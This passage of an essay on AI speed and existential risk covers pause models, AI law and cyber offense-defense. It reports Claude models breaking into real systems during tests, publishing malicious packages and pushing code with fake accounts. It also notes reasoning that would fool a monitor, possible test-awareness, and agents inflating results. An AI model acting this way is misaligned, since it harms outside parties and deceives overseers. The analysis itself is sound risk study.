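3. After the pause, the company follows the same full-speed path, but its cumulative hazard is now 1.386 × 0.356 = 0.493.
4. The AI already in use adds about 0.018 during the pause, which makes the total 0.511. The chance of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−0.511), or 40%.

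Both percentages are judgements that the AI Futures Project made in a worked example, not measurements. The 40% was originally the group's guess at the risk that would remain if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan applied the figure to a 12-month pause and calculated how productive safety research would have to be to reach it. The calculation therefore can't show that a pause would work, only that someone who accepts both numbers has to believe that each month of safety research removes about 8% of all later danger.

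The results depend heavily on how productive safety research is assumed to be during the pause, even when the 75% figure for full speed stays the same.

| Productivity of safety research | Chance of catastrophe with a 12-month pause |
|---|---|
| Zero | 76% |
| Half of Gan's figure | 57% |
| Gan's figure | 40% |
| Twice Gan's figure | 17% |

The timing of the pause matters too. On Gan's numbers, pausing halfway up the capability scale instead of at the start raises the chance of catastrophe to about 67%. The AI in use by then is much more dangerous, with a state risk of about 5% a month compared with 0.24% at the start, and the company has already been through a quarter of the risk it would face at full speed. For the later pause to do as well as the early one, safety research during it would have to be about four times as productive. That may be possible, since researchers would have a stronger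 AI to study and to help them.

Faster progress is dangerous in these models largely because Gan assumes that AI speeds up research into stronger AI but not safety research. By the end of the 18 months, research into stronger AI goes ten times as fast for the same computing power. Safety research depends on its share of computing power, not the amount, so doubling all of a company's computers wouldn't speed it up. If AI sped up both kinds of research equally, and people reached each new level of capability with the same safety knowledge at any pace, then going faster would make them safer because they would spend less time with each system.

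In the discussion of Aschenbrenner's draft, one commenter cited Yudkowsky's argument that the work of building an unsafe AGI is easier to split up than the work of building a safe one. If so, adding researchers would help the unsafe project more, and safety could fall behind. Someone else answered that safety depends on the effort people spend on it, not the time available, and that a poor and reckless society might waste any extra years.

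Gan's results partly support that answer. Even in a model where safety research takes time, a company can reduce the chance of catastrophe considerably without delaying any new AI, by moving computing power from customers to safety research. If the risk at full speed is 75%, this lowers it to 51%. If the risk is 25%, it falls to 14%. In both cases customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months.

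Gan also finds that a delay can make people safer even if progress afterwards is just as fast. In one policy, the company first spends all its computing power on safety research, then develops AI at the original pace. Its computing power quadruples in a year, so after a one-year delay it can match that pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use some of the rest for safety. A version of this policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe while keeping the monthly hazard below a fixed limit and delaying no advance by more than 12 months.

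But no policy can stay within both limits if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes. Without any safety knowledge, the final AI would be about 57 times as dangerous as the monthly limit allows, so safety research has to halve the danger almost six times. At the productivity Gan assumes, that takes at least 17 of the company's 30 months, even with all its computing power.

A company or country that slows down alone may also raise the risk for everyone. Gan models a follower that is six months behind the leader and initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas. If the leader stops, the follower catches up in 12 months. Some rules that slow the leader make its own AI safer but raise the risk for the world, because the follower can catch up when AI is already very capable.

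A joint pause avoids this problem, but it gets harder to sustain. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster either country could gain ground by secretly breaking the agreement. After two years, the follower would need only 5.7 months to catch up instead of 12. In Gan's example, both countries have reason to keep to the agreement for about 19 months, or about 32 if monitoring costs half as much. These numbers come from assumed payoffs, so they are weak evidence of how long a real agreement would last.

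### What if progress brings the end forward?

Even if faster progress doesn't make a catastrophe more likely, it may make one come sooner. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord asks readers to imagine that everything, including technology, institutions and moral attitudes, moves ahead by one year. People usually assume this would be good, because each year tends to be better than the one before. Ord points out that humanity's future will eventually end, and that the value of moving ahead depends on what ends it.

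Let V be the total value of the future, q₀ the value of a year like the present one, and q₁ the value of an extra year at the end. If something outside human control fixes the date of the end, such as the sun burning out, people lose a year like this one and gain a better one:

V − q₀ + q₁

But suppose the end comes from a technology that destroys humanity soon after someone invents it. Moving everything forward by a year then moves the end forward too, and people lose a year without getting anything back:

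V − q₀

Ord argues that the historical evidence that progress has improved people's lives can't settle the question, because it doesn't show whether progress will also bring forward humanity's end. He doesn't claim that progress is bad. He thinks economists have missed this problem because they usually assume that growth goes on forever, so a better year always replaces the one that people skipped. Others give less weight to the distant future, which hides the loss from an earlier end without removing it.

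The argument seems to conflict with Trammell and Aschenbrenner's, but the two start from different dangers. Suppose the year that people skip carries a state risk δ, and that skipping it really does remove that risk. If V′ is the value of the future from one year further on, then

V = q₀ + (1 − δ) × V′

Skipping the year is worthwhile if V′ is greater than V, which is true exactly when δ × V is greater than q₀. At a risk of 0.1% a year, people should skip the year if the future is worth more than a thousand years like this one. If all the danger lies in some future invention, skipping the year removes no risk, and Ord's loss remains. Someone who expects a long and valuable future therefore has good reason to spend less time exposed to state risks, but no reason to reach a dangerous step sooner.

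Uncertainty about how humanity will end may favour progress. If the final years are ten times as good as the present ones, advancing everything by a year is worthwhile as long as the end date has more than a 10% chance of being fixed. Ord considers this a promising defence of progress. The defence depends on how good the last years would be, however, and they might not be good if civilisation is wearing out or running short of resources.

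One reader of the essay questioned whether the present year contains more good than bad. If the suffering of animals on factory farms outweighs the good in human lives, and progress will end factory farming, people should want to get past this period sooner, even if humanity also ends sooner. Ord accepted that this could be right, but noted that it isn't the usual argument for progress.

Another objection is that if societies stop advancing, their institutions may decay until they can no longer handle disasters they once could have. This is compatible with Ord's argument, which compares faster progress with slower progress, not with stagnation. A society could have good reason to keep advancing without having reason to speed up.

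Others have objected that nobody can advance everything at once. Governments and donors fund particular kinds of research and reform, so some areas always advance faster than others. Ord agrees, but he thinks this further weakens the case for speeding up progress in general. If advancing everything would do harm and advancing some parts would do good, then advancing the remaining parts must do more harm than the average. He suspects that moral and institutional progress may be worth speeding up, and that technological and economic progress may not be.

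## Do safety research and government keep up with AI?

Faster progress is dangerous in Gan's models largely because AI speeds up research into stronger AI but not safety research. By 2026 there was some evidence on whether AI has this effect, because AI companies were using their own models for engineering work and outside researchers had begun to examine the results. There was also evidence on how quickly governments can act, because the European Commission had proposed its AI Act in 2021, long enough ago to see whether the law has kept up with the technology.

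### Low risk, for now

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes reports on how likely its systems are to cause a catastrophe. Its *Risk Report* (2026) claims that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, and that severe misalignment is very unlikely to be present throughout a model's behaviour unnoticed. If such misalignment were present, Anthropic thought it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. The company raised its overall rating of the danger from "very low" to "low", as the security blog ai.rud.is notes in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

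METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a review of these claims in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They thought the evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment, and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Non-public examples also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside. Their review was fairly brief and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they couldn't independently test most of the claims.

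The argument that a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe gets weaker as models become more capable. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 10% chance of being seriously misaligned, a 1% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe if misaligned, and a 50% chance of getting past the safeguards. The overall risk is 0.05%. If a later model has a 50% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe and nothing else changes, the risk is 2.5%, or fifty times as high. Improvements in alignment and safeguards would together have to cut the risk fiftyfold to bring it back to 0.05%.

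METR has also reviewed Anthropic's claims about a different danger, that AI will take over research and development. In May, METR (2026) accepted that this risk was very low for the models of the time, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. The company had cited a survey of how its staff used the model, which had a small sample and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR was persuaded partly by evidence from after the model's release, including the lack of public reports that it had automated any key field. Such evidence is a sensible basis for judging a model already in use, but a company doesn't have it when deciding whether to release a new one.

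By November the margin had narrowed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again judged the catastrophic risk to be low, this time for the models Anthropic had in July, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In November, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #193*, also quoted a warning in Anthropic's share-offering documents that the company "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

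Tests of AI research ability are also becoming less informative. Anthropic's best task-based tests have saturated, according to ai.rud.is, so models score too close to the maximum for the tests to tell them apart. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the abilities that matter for AI research became harder to measure as they improved. Better access doesn't fully solve this. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic showed METR extensive private data, but much of it had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. So nobody can fully measure what the models can do, and competition makes measuring it harder for outsiders. This doesn't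 mean that the risk is high, and METR's best guess each time was that it was low.

### Break-ins during safety tests

In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' computers during security tests. The tests were "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model tries to retrieve a secret piece of data from a fictional target. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open.

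Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It found an email provider that allowed anonymous registration, opened an account on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed, and uploaded three versions of a malicious package. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One of them leaked login details, which the model used to enter a security company's database. The model described the internet as a simulation throughout its written reasoning.

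Anthropic at first largely accepted that reasoning and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. Its researchers then edited the evidence shown to Mythos 5 and reran the model from various points in the record. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

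Anthropic's pre-release tests had given no warning of misalignment this severe. The company did not find one of the four incidents, which dated from January, until August. By then it had trained at least two newer models that had caused incidents of their own. A monitor that reads models' reasoning for signs of sabotage would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that no real system was at risk.

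But the same assessment also contains evidence that safety is improving. In a replica of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught this behaviour. The company believes the incidents wouldn't have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended. Isolating a test takes ordinary engineering and doesn't require a breakthrough in alignment.

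Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute disagree about how far to trust the improvement. The institute had run separate tests with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. In one, it submitted malicious code to a software project whose real developer had nothing to do with the test, then used fake accounts to press for approval. Newer models behaved much better when the two organisations studied the case. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have helped, but the institute can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised a test.

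If the institute's worry is right, a fall from 80% to 30% partly reflects models' ability to detect tests, and their real behaviour may have improved by less than that. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* draws on 25 expert interviews to map other ways oversight could weaken, covering people's ability to audit models, monitor them in use and investigate incidents.

Each of the four models in Anthropic's assessment was trying to finish the exercise. None pursued a goal of its own, worked with other agents or tried to hide what it had done. The incidents are therefore good evidence that a capable company can misjudge how its models will behave and take months to find out. They provide little evidence about the chance that a model would try to take control from humanity. Estimating a probability of extinction from them would require further assumptions about what a stronger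 model with the same faults would do.

### Can AI help safety research catch up?

Accelerationists can reply that stronger models also speed up safety research, and some safety researchers are counting on this. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind wrote that AI might speed up its own development, leaving people very little calendar time to notice problems. AI would then also have to help speed up the work of reducing risk. But needing AI's help doesn't show that AI can provide it.

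AI can already speed up some kinds of safety work. To look for more incidents, Anthropic used a simple scan to search about 481 million transcripts, which are records of what its models had done. The scan flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. A person spending one minute on each flagged transcript would have needed about 77 working years. Claude found no further cases as serious as the four already known. The help was not fully reliable, though, because an earlier AI search of a smaller set had missed the transcripts that contained the January incident.

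Searching records is a task with a fairly clear answer. METR (2026) found that agents inside AI companies complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress is easy to verify. In original research, nobody knows in advance what a good result looks like. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), summarised in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, tested agents on two research questions that people had already answered but whose answers were not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results.

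In a more controlled test, the research group Epoch AI asked two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to invent a better way of training AI after its initial training (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each had 3,000 hours on specialised chips and no internet access. Epoch compared their methods with one that humans had recently invented, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that method.

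On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques. Its method also made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% once Epoch adjusted for this. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Newer models that had probably read about the human method still fell short of it, so they had trouble carrying out an idea as well as coming up with one.

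Fable 5 and Sol both made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs and letting luck produce a higher score. Fable 5's own notes described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention its reruns at all. An inflated result wastes money and a colleague's time in capability research, but in safety research it could persuade a company to release a dangerous model.

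Epoch tested capability research, so its result doesn't show that AI helps safety research less than capability research. If anything, the result should slightly reassure people who fear that AI is about to take over its own development. The test also covered only one task, and Owen and Bye add that progress has been "exceptionally fast", with recent models scoring far better than models from a year earlier would have. There is less evidence about safety research itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #194*, reported that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model newer than the two Epoch compared, underperforms on safety research tasks.

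As with attack and defence, the effect on existential risk depends on how much AI speeds up safety research compared with capability research. AI could make safety research much faster and still lengthen the period of danger if it sped up capability research even more.

If AI is most useful where answers are easy to check, it will tend to help capability research more than safety research, at least until somebody invents better ways to check safety. A company can find out in days whether a new training method raises a model's score on programming problems. Finding out whether a model will behave well when nobody is testing it is much harder. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that researchers have no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that good scores on alignment tests may only show that training taught the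 models to game the tests.

The gap depends on companies' choices as well as on the nature of the research. Cotra notes that after the 2026 incidents, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. Gan found that moving computing power to safety research could reduce risk without delaying any new system.

### Why laws tend to arrive late

People worried about the speed of technology long before modern AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around it and change is expensive. One of his examples was a British commission in the early days of motoring that thought the car's worst problem was dust from untarred roads.

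Collingridge didn't think better forecasting would solve this. He recommended choosing technologies and policies that people could easily correct after finding a mistake. That is good advice for cars and power stations, but like the computer virus analogy, it is weak when the mistake could be an existential catastrophe.

The legal scholar Gary Marchant and his co-editors later popularised a related idea, the "pacing problem", in a 2011 book on the growing gap between new technologies and their oversight. Technology changes quickly, while legislatures, regulators and courts follow procedures that are slow partly by design, since consultation and appeals protect people from bad laws. A government that dropped these steps could keep up better, but it would make more mistakes, some of them hard to undo.

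### The EU AI Act and the models it governs

The European Union's AI Act is the broadest law on AI so far, and its dates are easy to compare with the technology's.

| Date | Step in the law | AI at the time |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | OpenAI's GPT-3 is ten months old |
| December 2023 | Parliament and member states agree on the main terms | ChatGPT is a year old |
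| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | A month later, OpenAI previews o1, which works through problems at length before answering |
| February 2025 | Bans on a few uses begin | The Chinese company DeepSeek has just released a rival to o1 |
| August 2025 | Duties begin for makers of general-purpose models | OpenAI releases GPT-5 five days later |
| August 2026 | The Commission can begin to fine those makers | OpenAI and Anthropic have just disclosed that their models escaped tests or broke into real systems |

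The EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models became binding four years and three months after the Act was proposed, and the original proposal didn't include them. Enforcement began a year later. Companies release models much faster. Last Week in AI (2026) lists GPT-6 Sol on September 22, 2026 and its successor, GPT-6.1 Sol, a week later, with two new Anthropic models in the same period.

The European Parliament doesn't have to pass a new act for each AI model. The AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models, which include assessing and reducing serious risks, apply by default to any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. A new model above that threshold is covered as soon as it goes on the European market. Counting new models therefore overstates how far the law lags behind AI. The law falls behind only when AI changes in ways it doesn't provide for.

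A slow procedure can give lawmakers a chance to learn, as Collingridge would have expected, and this happened at least once, with the European Union's AI Act. The 2021 proposal regulated AI by its use, such as sorting job applications, and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added those rules during the negotiations, which ChatGPT's success made more urgent. If the Union had passed the original text quickly, it would have had a law in time for ChatGPT, but without the rules for general-purpose models.

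The 2026 incidents may point to another gap in the Act, which mostly exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. The four incidents in Anthropic's assessment all happened in the kind of evaluation it runs before release. Lawyers could dispute whether a simulation that someone accidentally connected to the internet counts as a test in real-world conditions.

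Other parts of the law are behind schedule. Most of the rules on high-risk uses, such as AI for hiring or policing, were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, largely because the technical standards that companies would follow weren't ready. That would be six years and seven months after the law was first proposed. The delay is good evidence that large regulatory systems move slowly. It is weak evidence about existential risk, because these rules mainly protect people from discrimination and faulty products and might not have reduced the gravest dangers even if they had applied on time.

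Governments can also move faster than this. California's 2025 law on the largest AI developers went from bill to binding rules in just under a year. It requires much less than the European law, mainly that the companies publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The US Senate reacted within weeks to the tests that went wrong. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026 that its models had broken out of a test environment. A Senate subcommittee held a hearing titled "Rogue AI" 71 days later. METR's president testified there and published his testimony as *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026). The hearing shows that legislators noticed the problem, though a hearing alone doesn't make anyone safer.

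International agreement is further behind. At a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that advanced AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, but the declaration set no limits. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign even the general closing statement. The Council of Europe has opened a binding AI treaty for signature, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and excludes national defence. As of December 2026, no treaty limits how capable AI systems may be.

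Lack of political will only partly explains why lawmaking lags behind AI. Cotra argues that people lack the basic knowledge needed to discuss safety standards, such as how large the current risk of losing control is and how well companies' precautions work. A government can't write a useful limit into law if nobody knows how to measure what it limits. Some of the delay in lawmaking therefore comes from the delay in safety research, and speeding up parliaments wouldn't remove it.

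### Does slow adoption leave enough time?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the pace of lawmaking should be compared with how quickly people adopt AI, rather than how quickly new models appear. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of products that use those methods, and the adoption of those products. A new model may appear every few weeks, but hospitals, courts and factories change their work much more slowly. Electric motors took about forty years to transform factories because owners first had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. If AI spreads in a similar way, its largest effects will take decades and institutions will have time to adapt.

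They add that organisations are most careful where mistakes do the most harm. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, performed well according to its developer but missed about two-thirds of cases in a real hospital. Failures like this make hospitals and regulators demand better evidence, which slows adoption further. On this view, people can control AI with familiar methods such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may access, without first solving alignment completely.

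The evidence from 2026 partly supports them. Isolating the tests from the internet would have prevented the break-ins in Anthropic's assessment. Agents that could do weeks of programming still couldn't produce research that experts would accept. Five years is also reasonably prompt for a law if the changes it governs take forty.

But slow adoption protects people only from dangers that come from using AI. The fifteen systems that installed Mythos 5's package didn't need to be using Claude, because the model reached them through ordinary software while it was still being tested. AI companies also adopt AI unusually quickly. METR found agents already doing significant engineering work inside them, so adoption may be fastest in the industry that builds the next models.

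Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this will lead to a sudden jump in what AI can do in the world, since progress also depends on experience that machines can't gather in a laboratory. If they are right, legislators can correct a flawed law before the technology has spread far. Gan's models instead assume that AI could go from automating software engineering to surpassing the best human experts in 18 months. The European Union took nearly three times as long to turn its proposed AI law into duties for the companies that build AI models. On Gan's schedule, any law meant to make the transition safer would have to be in force before the transition began.

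## Does AI help those who defend software more than those who attack it?

If faster technology helps defenders anywhere, it should help them in computer security, because a programmer can sometimes fix a flaw in an afternoon, while a parliament needs years to pass a law. Security researchers also publish their findings in unusual detail, so the field offers the best-documented test of whether acceleration favours defence. Few cyberattacks could end humanity, so the evidence matters here mainly for what it shows about how defenders keep up.

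### Why more searching can help attackers first and defenders later

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when both sides of a conflict put in more effort. One of their examples is the search for zero-days, which are software flaws known to an attacker but not to the people who could fix them. Both sides search the same program, and the attacker gains only from flaws that the defender doesn't find.

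Suppose the program has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D. If the two sides search independently, the defender has found any given flaw with probability D/N, so the attacker can expect

S = A × (1 − D/N)

zero-days. In a program with 100 flaws, if each side finds 10, they will mostly be different ones, and the attacker ends up with 9 zero-days. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25. But if each finds 90, the attacker is back to 9, and if each finds all 100, there are none left. More effort on both sides therefore helps attackers until each side can find half the flaws, and after that it helps defenders.

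Better AI tools have the same effect as more effort, so the model predicts a dangerous period followed by a safer one. It also helps explain a pessimistic argument by the security researcher Eric Rescorla, which Garfinkel and Dafoe discuss. Rescorla thought attackers would rarely rediscover the flaws that defenders fix, so fixing them would barely hinder attackers. This is true in the model when each side finds only a small share of the flaws. If each finds 5 out of 1,000, the defender's fixes remove, on average, only 0.5% of the flaws the attacker has found.

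The model assumes that attackers and defenders find flaws independently. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that defenders do better if both sides tend to find the same flaws, which could happen if both use similar automated tools. They also assumed that nobody adds new flaws, which is less realistic now that AI writes so much code. Suppose programmers add 100 flaws a year and defenders find 90% of the flaws present each year. About 11 remain after each search. If AI lets programmers write three times as much code of the same quality, about 33 remain.

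The prediction also depends on defenders making the effort. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a study of organisations that lag behind in security, objects that many companies may not invest in defence at all. If a company doesn't, D in the formula is zero and attackers can keep using every flaw they find, however good the available defensive tools are.

### A flaw found in time

Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) is about HAWK, a proposed method for making digital signatures, which let a computer check who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. HAWK's designers, some of them at Leiden, wanted it to withstand attacks from future quantum computers. Experts had reviewed it for two years in a competition held by NIST, the US standards agency, before the weakness was found.

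Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that its Claude Mythos Preview model found a much better attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. Several copies of the model worked together, reading published research and running calculations. The researcher supervising them was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly advised on managing the project. The copies found a hidden symmetry in the mathematical structure HAWK relied on. For the smallest version of HAWK, this cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack, but they would have needed keys twice as long to be as secure as people had thought, which removed much of HAWK's appeal.

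Anthropic told the designers in June and published the attack on July 28. According to Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, the designers confirmed the finding and withdrew HAWK the day after publication. No product used HAWK, so nobody had to install a fix.

This is better evidence for defence than Kurzweil's analogy with computer viruses, because no machine had to be infected before defenders could learn about the weakness. But that was largely due to NIST's competition, which publishes proposed designs and lets people attack them for years before anyone relies on them. In an earlier round, researchers broke another candidate, SIKE, in an hour on a laptop. AI strengthened an existing safeguard, and a technology that companies release without such a review wouldn't get the same protection.

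Attackers and defenders may find different flaws even if they use the same model. During the search, one copy of Claude dismissed the crucial idea as unworkable before another copy worked out how to use it.

Defenders also have to check what AI gives them. In the same programme of research, Claude took about a week to improve an attack on a weakened form of AES, a cipher that protects much of the world's internet traffic. The attack doesn't threaten the full cipher. Two researchers then spent nearly a month confirming that it was correct. A standards agency has to verify a claimed attack before replacing a cipher because of it, whereas an attacker with a practical method can try it on a target.

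### Weaknesses in systems people already use

RSA is an older method of encrypting and signing messages. Its security depends on how hard it is to split a very large number into its prime factors, and longer numbers are safer. In *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, Kovacs (2026) reports that AI agents working with cryptographers found cheaper ways to forge signatures and factor keys for 1,024-bit RSA. Keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure.

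AI has also made existing methods of attack easier to run. In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Stephen Weis used Claude to adapt factoring software for graphics processors, then factored an 896-bit challenge number. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) puts the effort at ten days and about 30 years of processor time, or roughly 1,100 processors running at once. Ivezic (2026) notes in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that it was the second factoring record in 16 days.

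Withdrawing 1024-bit RSA is slow. Longer keys have been available for decades, and NIST told US government agencies to stop signing with 1024-bit keys after 2013. The remaining keys are in use because their owners haven't replaced the equipment or don't know it needs replacing. Finding new weaknesses in these keys helps defenders only if it persuades the owners to act.

The problem may extend beyond obsolete keys. On December 2, three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the National Security Agency told the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist both quantum and ordinary computers. Paoletto (2026) reports in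 *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that eight technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, supported the call for a faster transition.

Experts interviewed by Geller (2026) in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. NIST (2026) examined Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards, so defenders already have replacements for the older methods. People's safety depends on how quickly organisations can switch to them. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) calls the ability to switch quickly a better measure of readiness than confidence in any one algorithm.

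The agencies did not say which systems were affected. Secrecy gives defenders time, but it also keeps most of them from knowing what to fix. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) describes the legal scholar Peter Swire's argument that openness usually helps defenders in software, because flaws are hard to keep secret and publicity pushes programmers to fix them. The argument is weaker where fixes take years. Even a vague warning may help attackers a little, because people who know that a weakness exists have a reason to keep looking. Claude at first refused to look for a better attack on AES because it thought the task was impossible, but it succeeded after a researcher told it to keep trying.

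### Finding a flaw is not the same as fixing it

Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula treats a flaw as harmless once a defender finds it. In practice someone has to write a repair, called a patch, and then every user has to install it. If a share u of targets has not installed the patches, the number of flaws an attacker can use against an average target becomes

S = A × (1 − (1 − u) × D/N)

In a program with 100 flaws, missing patches change the result considerably.

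| Flaws found by each side | Usable flaws if everyone patches | If 20% of targets are unpatched | If 50% are unpatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.2 | 9.5 |
| 50 | 25 | 30 | 37.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 25.2 | 49.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 20 | 50 |

If a fifth of targets are unpatched, better searching still helps defenders eventually, but the risk starts falling later and never reaches zero. Once half are unpatched, every improvement in the tools helps attackers, even though defenders have the same tools.

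Even before AI became good at finding flaws, attackers often exploited them faster than organisations patched them. Google's security company Mandiant found that attackers took an average of five days to exploit newly disclosed flaws in 2023, down from 63 days in 2018 and 2019. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that organisations took about 55 days after a patch became available to fix half of the critical flaws that attackers were known to use. On those figures, well over half of targets were still unpatched when a typical attack began. These figures cover the most heavily attacked flaws, so they are worse than the average for all software.

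AI can shorten some of these steps and not others. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw that a patch fixed, and AI makes such comparisons faster. It can also write patches faster. But a hospital still has to test a patch and find a time to restart its machines. Suppose attackers need 30 days to exploit a flaw, while defenders need 10 days to write a patch and 50 to install it. Targets are then exposed for 30 days. If AI makes both the attack and the writing of the patch ten times as fast, attackers need 3 days and defenders need 51, so targets are exposed for 48 days. Slow manufacturing and lawmaking had the same effect in the earlier example of a defence that depends on more than research.

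Anthropic writes that the people who sort, verify and fix software bugs are already struggling to keep up with the number that AI finds. Automatic updates can get fixes to browsers and phones much sooner. Industrial machinery, medical devices and old routers may go unpatched for years, and some of their manufacturers no longer exist. AI could therefore make well-maintained software safer and neglected software more dangerous.

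### Proving that some flaws are absent

Formal verification aims to keep flaws out of software, so that defenders don't have to race to patch them. It mathematically proves that a program behaves as specified. This used to be too slow for most software. Specialists needed about 20 person-years to verify seL4, a small operating-system kernel. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann predicted that AI would make the method mainstream (discussed in Willison, 2025).

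Ten months later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, had written proofs about 123 widely used open-source libraries. The project started from existing "fuzz tests", which feed a program vast numbers of generated inputs to see whether any make it crash. Passing such a test shows only that the inputs tried were harmless. Claude instead proved statements about every possible input up to a certain size, and a separate program called Rocq checked the proofs. Users don't have to trust Claude's reasoning, because Rocq rejects a proof with an invalid step.

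According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude's proofs took a few weeks and covered 239 places where a test sends data into the libraries. For any input under 64 megabytes, the tested program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Attackers can often use memory errors to take control of a machine.

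The guarantee applies to a mathematical model of a simple computer, with a RISC-V processor, a fixed amount of memory and a program that does one thing at a time. Most laptops and phones use other kinds of processor. The libraries may also have flaws in parts that the tests don't reach. A program can also be dangerous without crashing, for instance by showing one patient's records to another. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove. A proof that a program carried out HAWK's instructions correctly would not have revealed the weakness in HAWK itself.

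Some of these limits may not last. A week after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) described a machine-checked proof covering a complete Linux program on x86, the type of processor in most servers. The proof covered only one program, but researchers had produced it with AI models and expert guidance, and they were building tools to make such proofs reusable.

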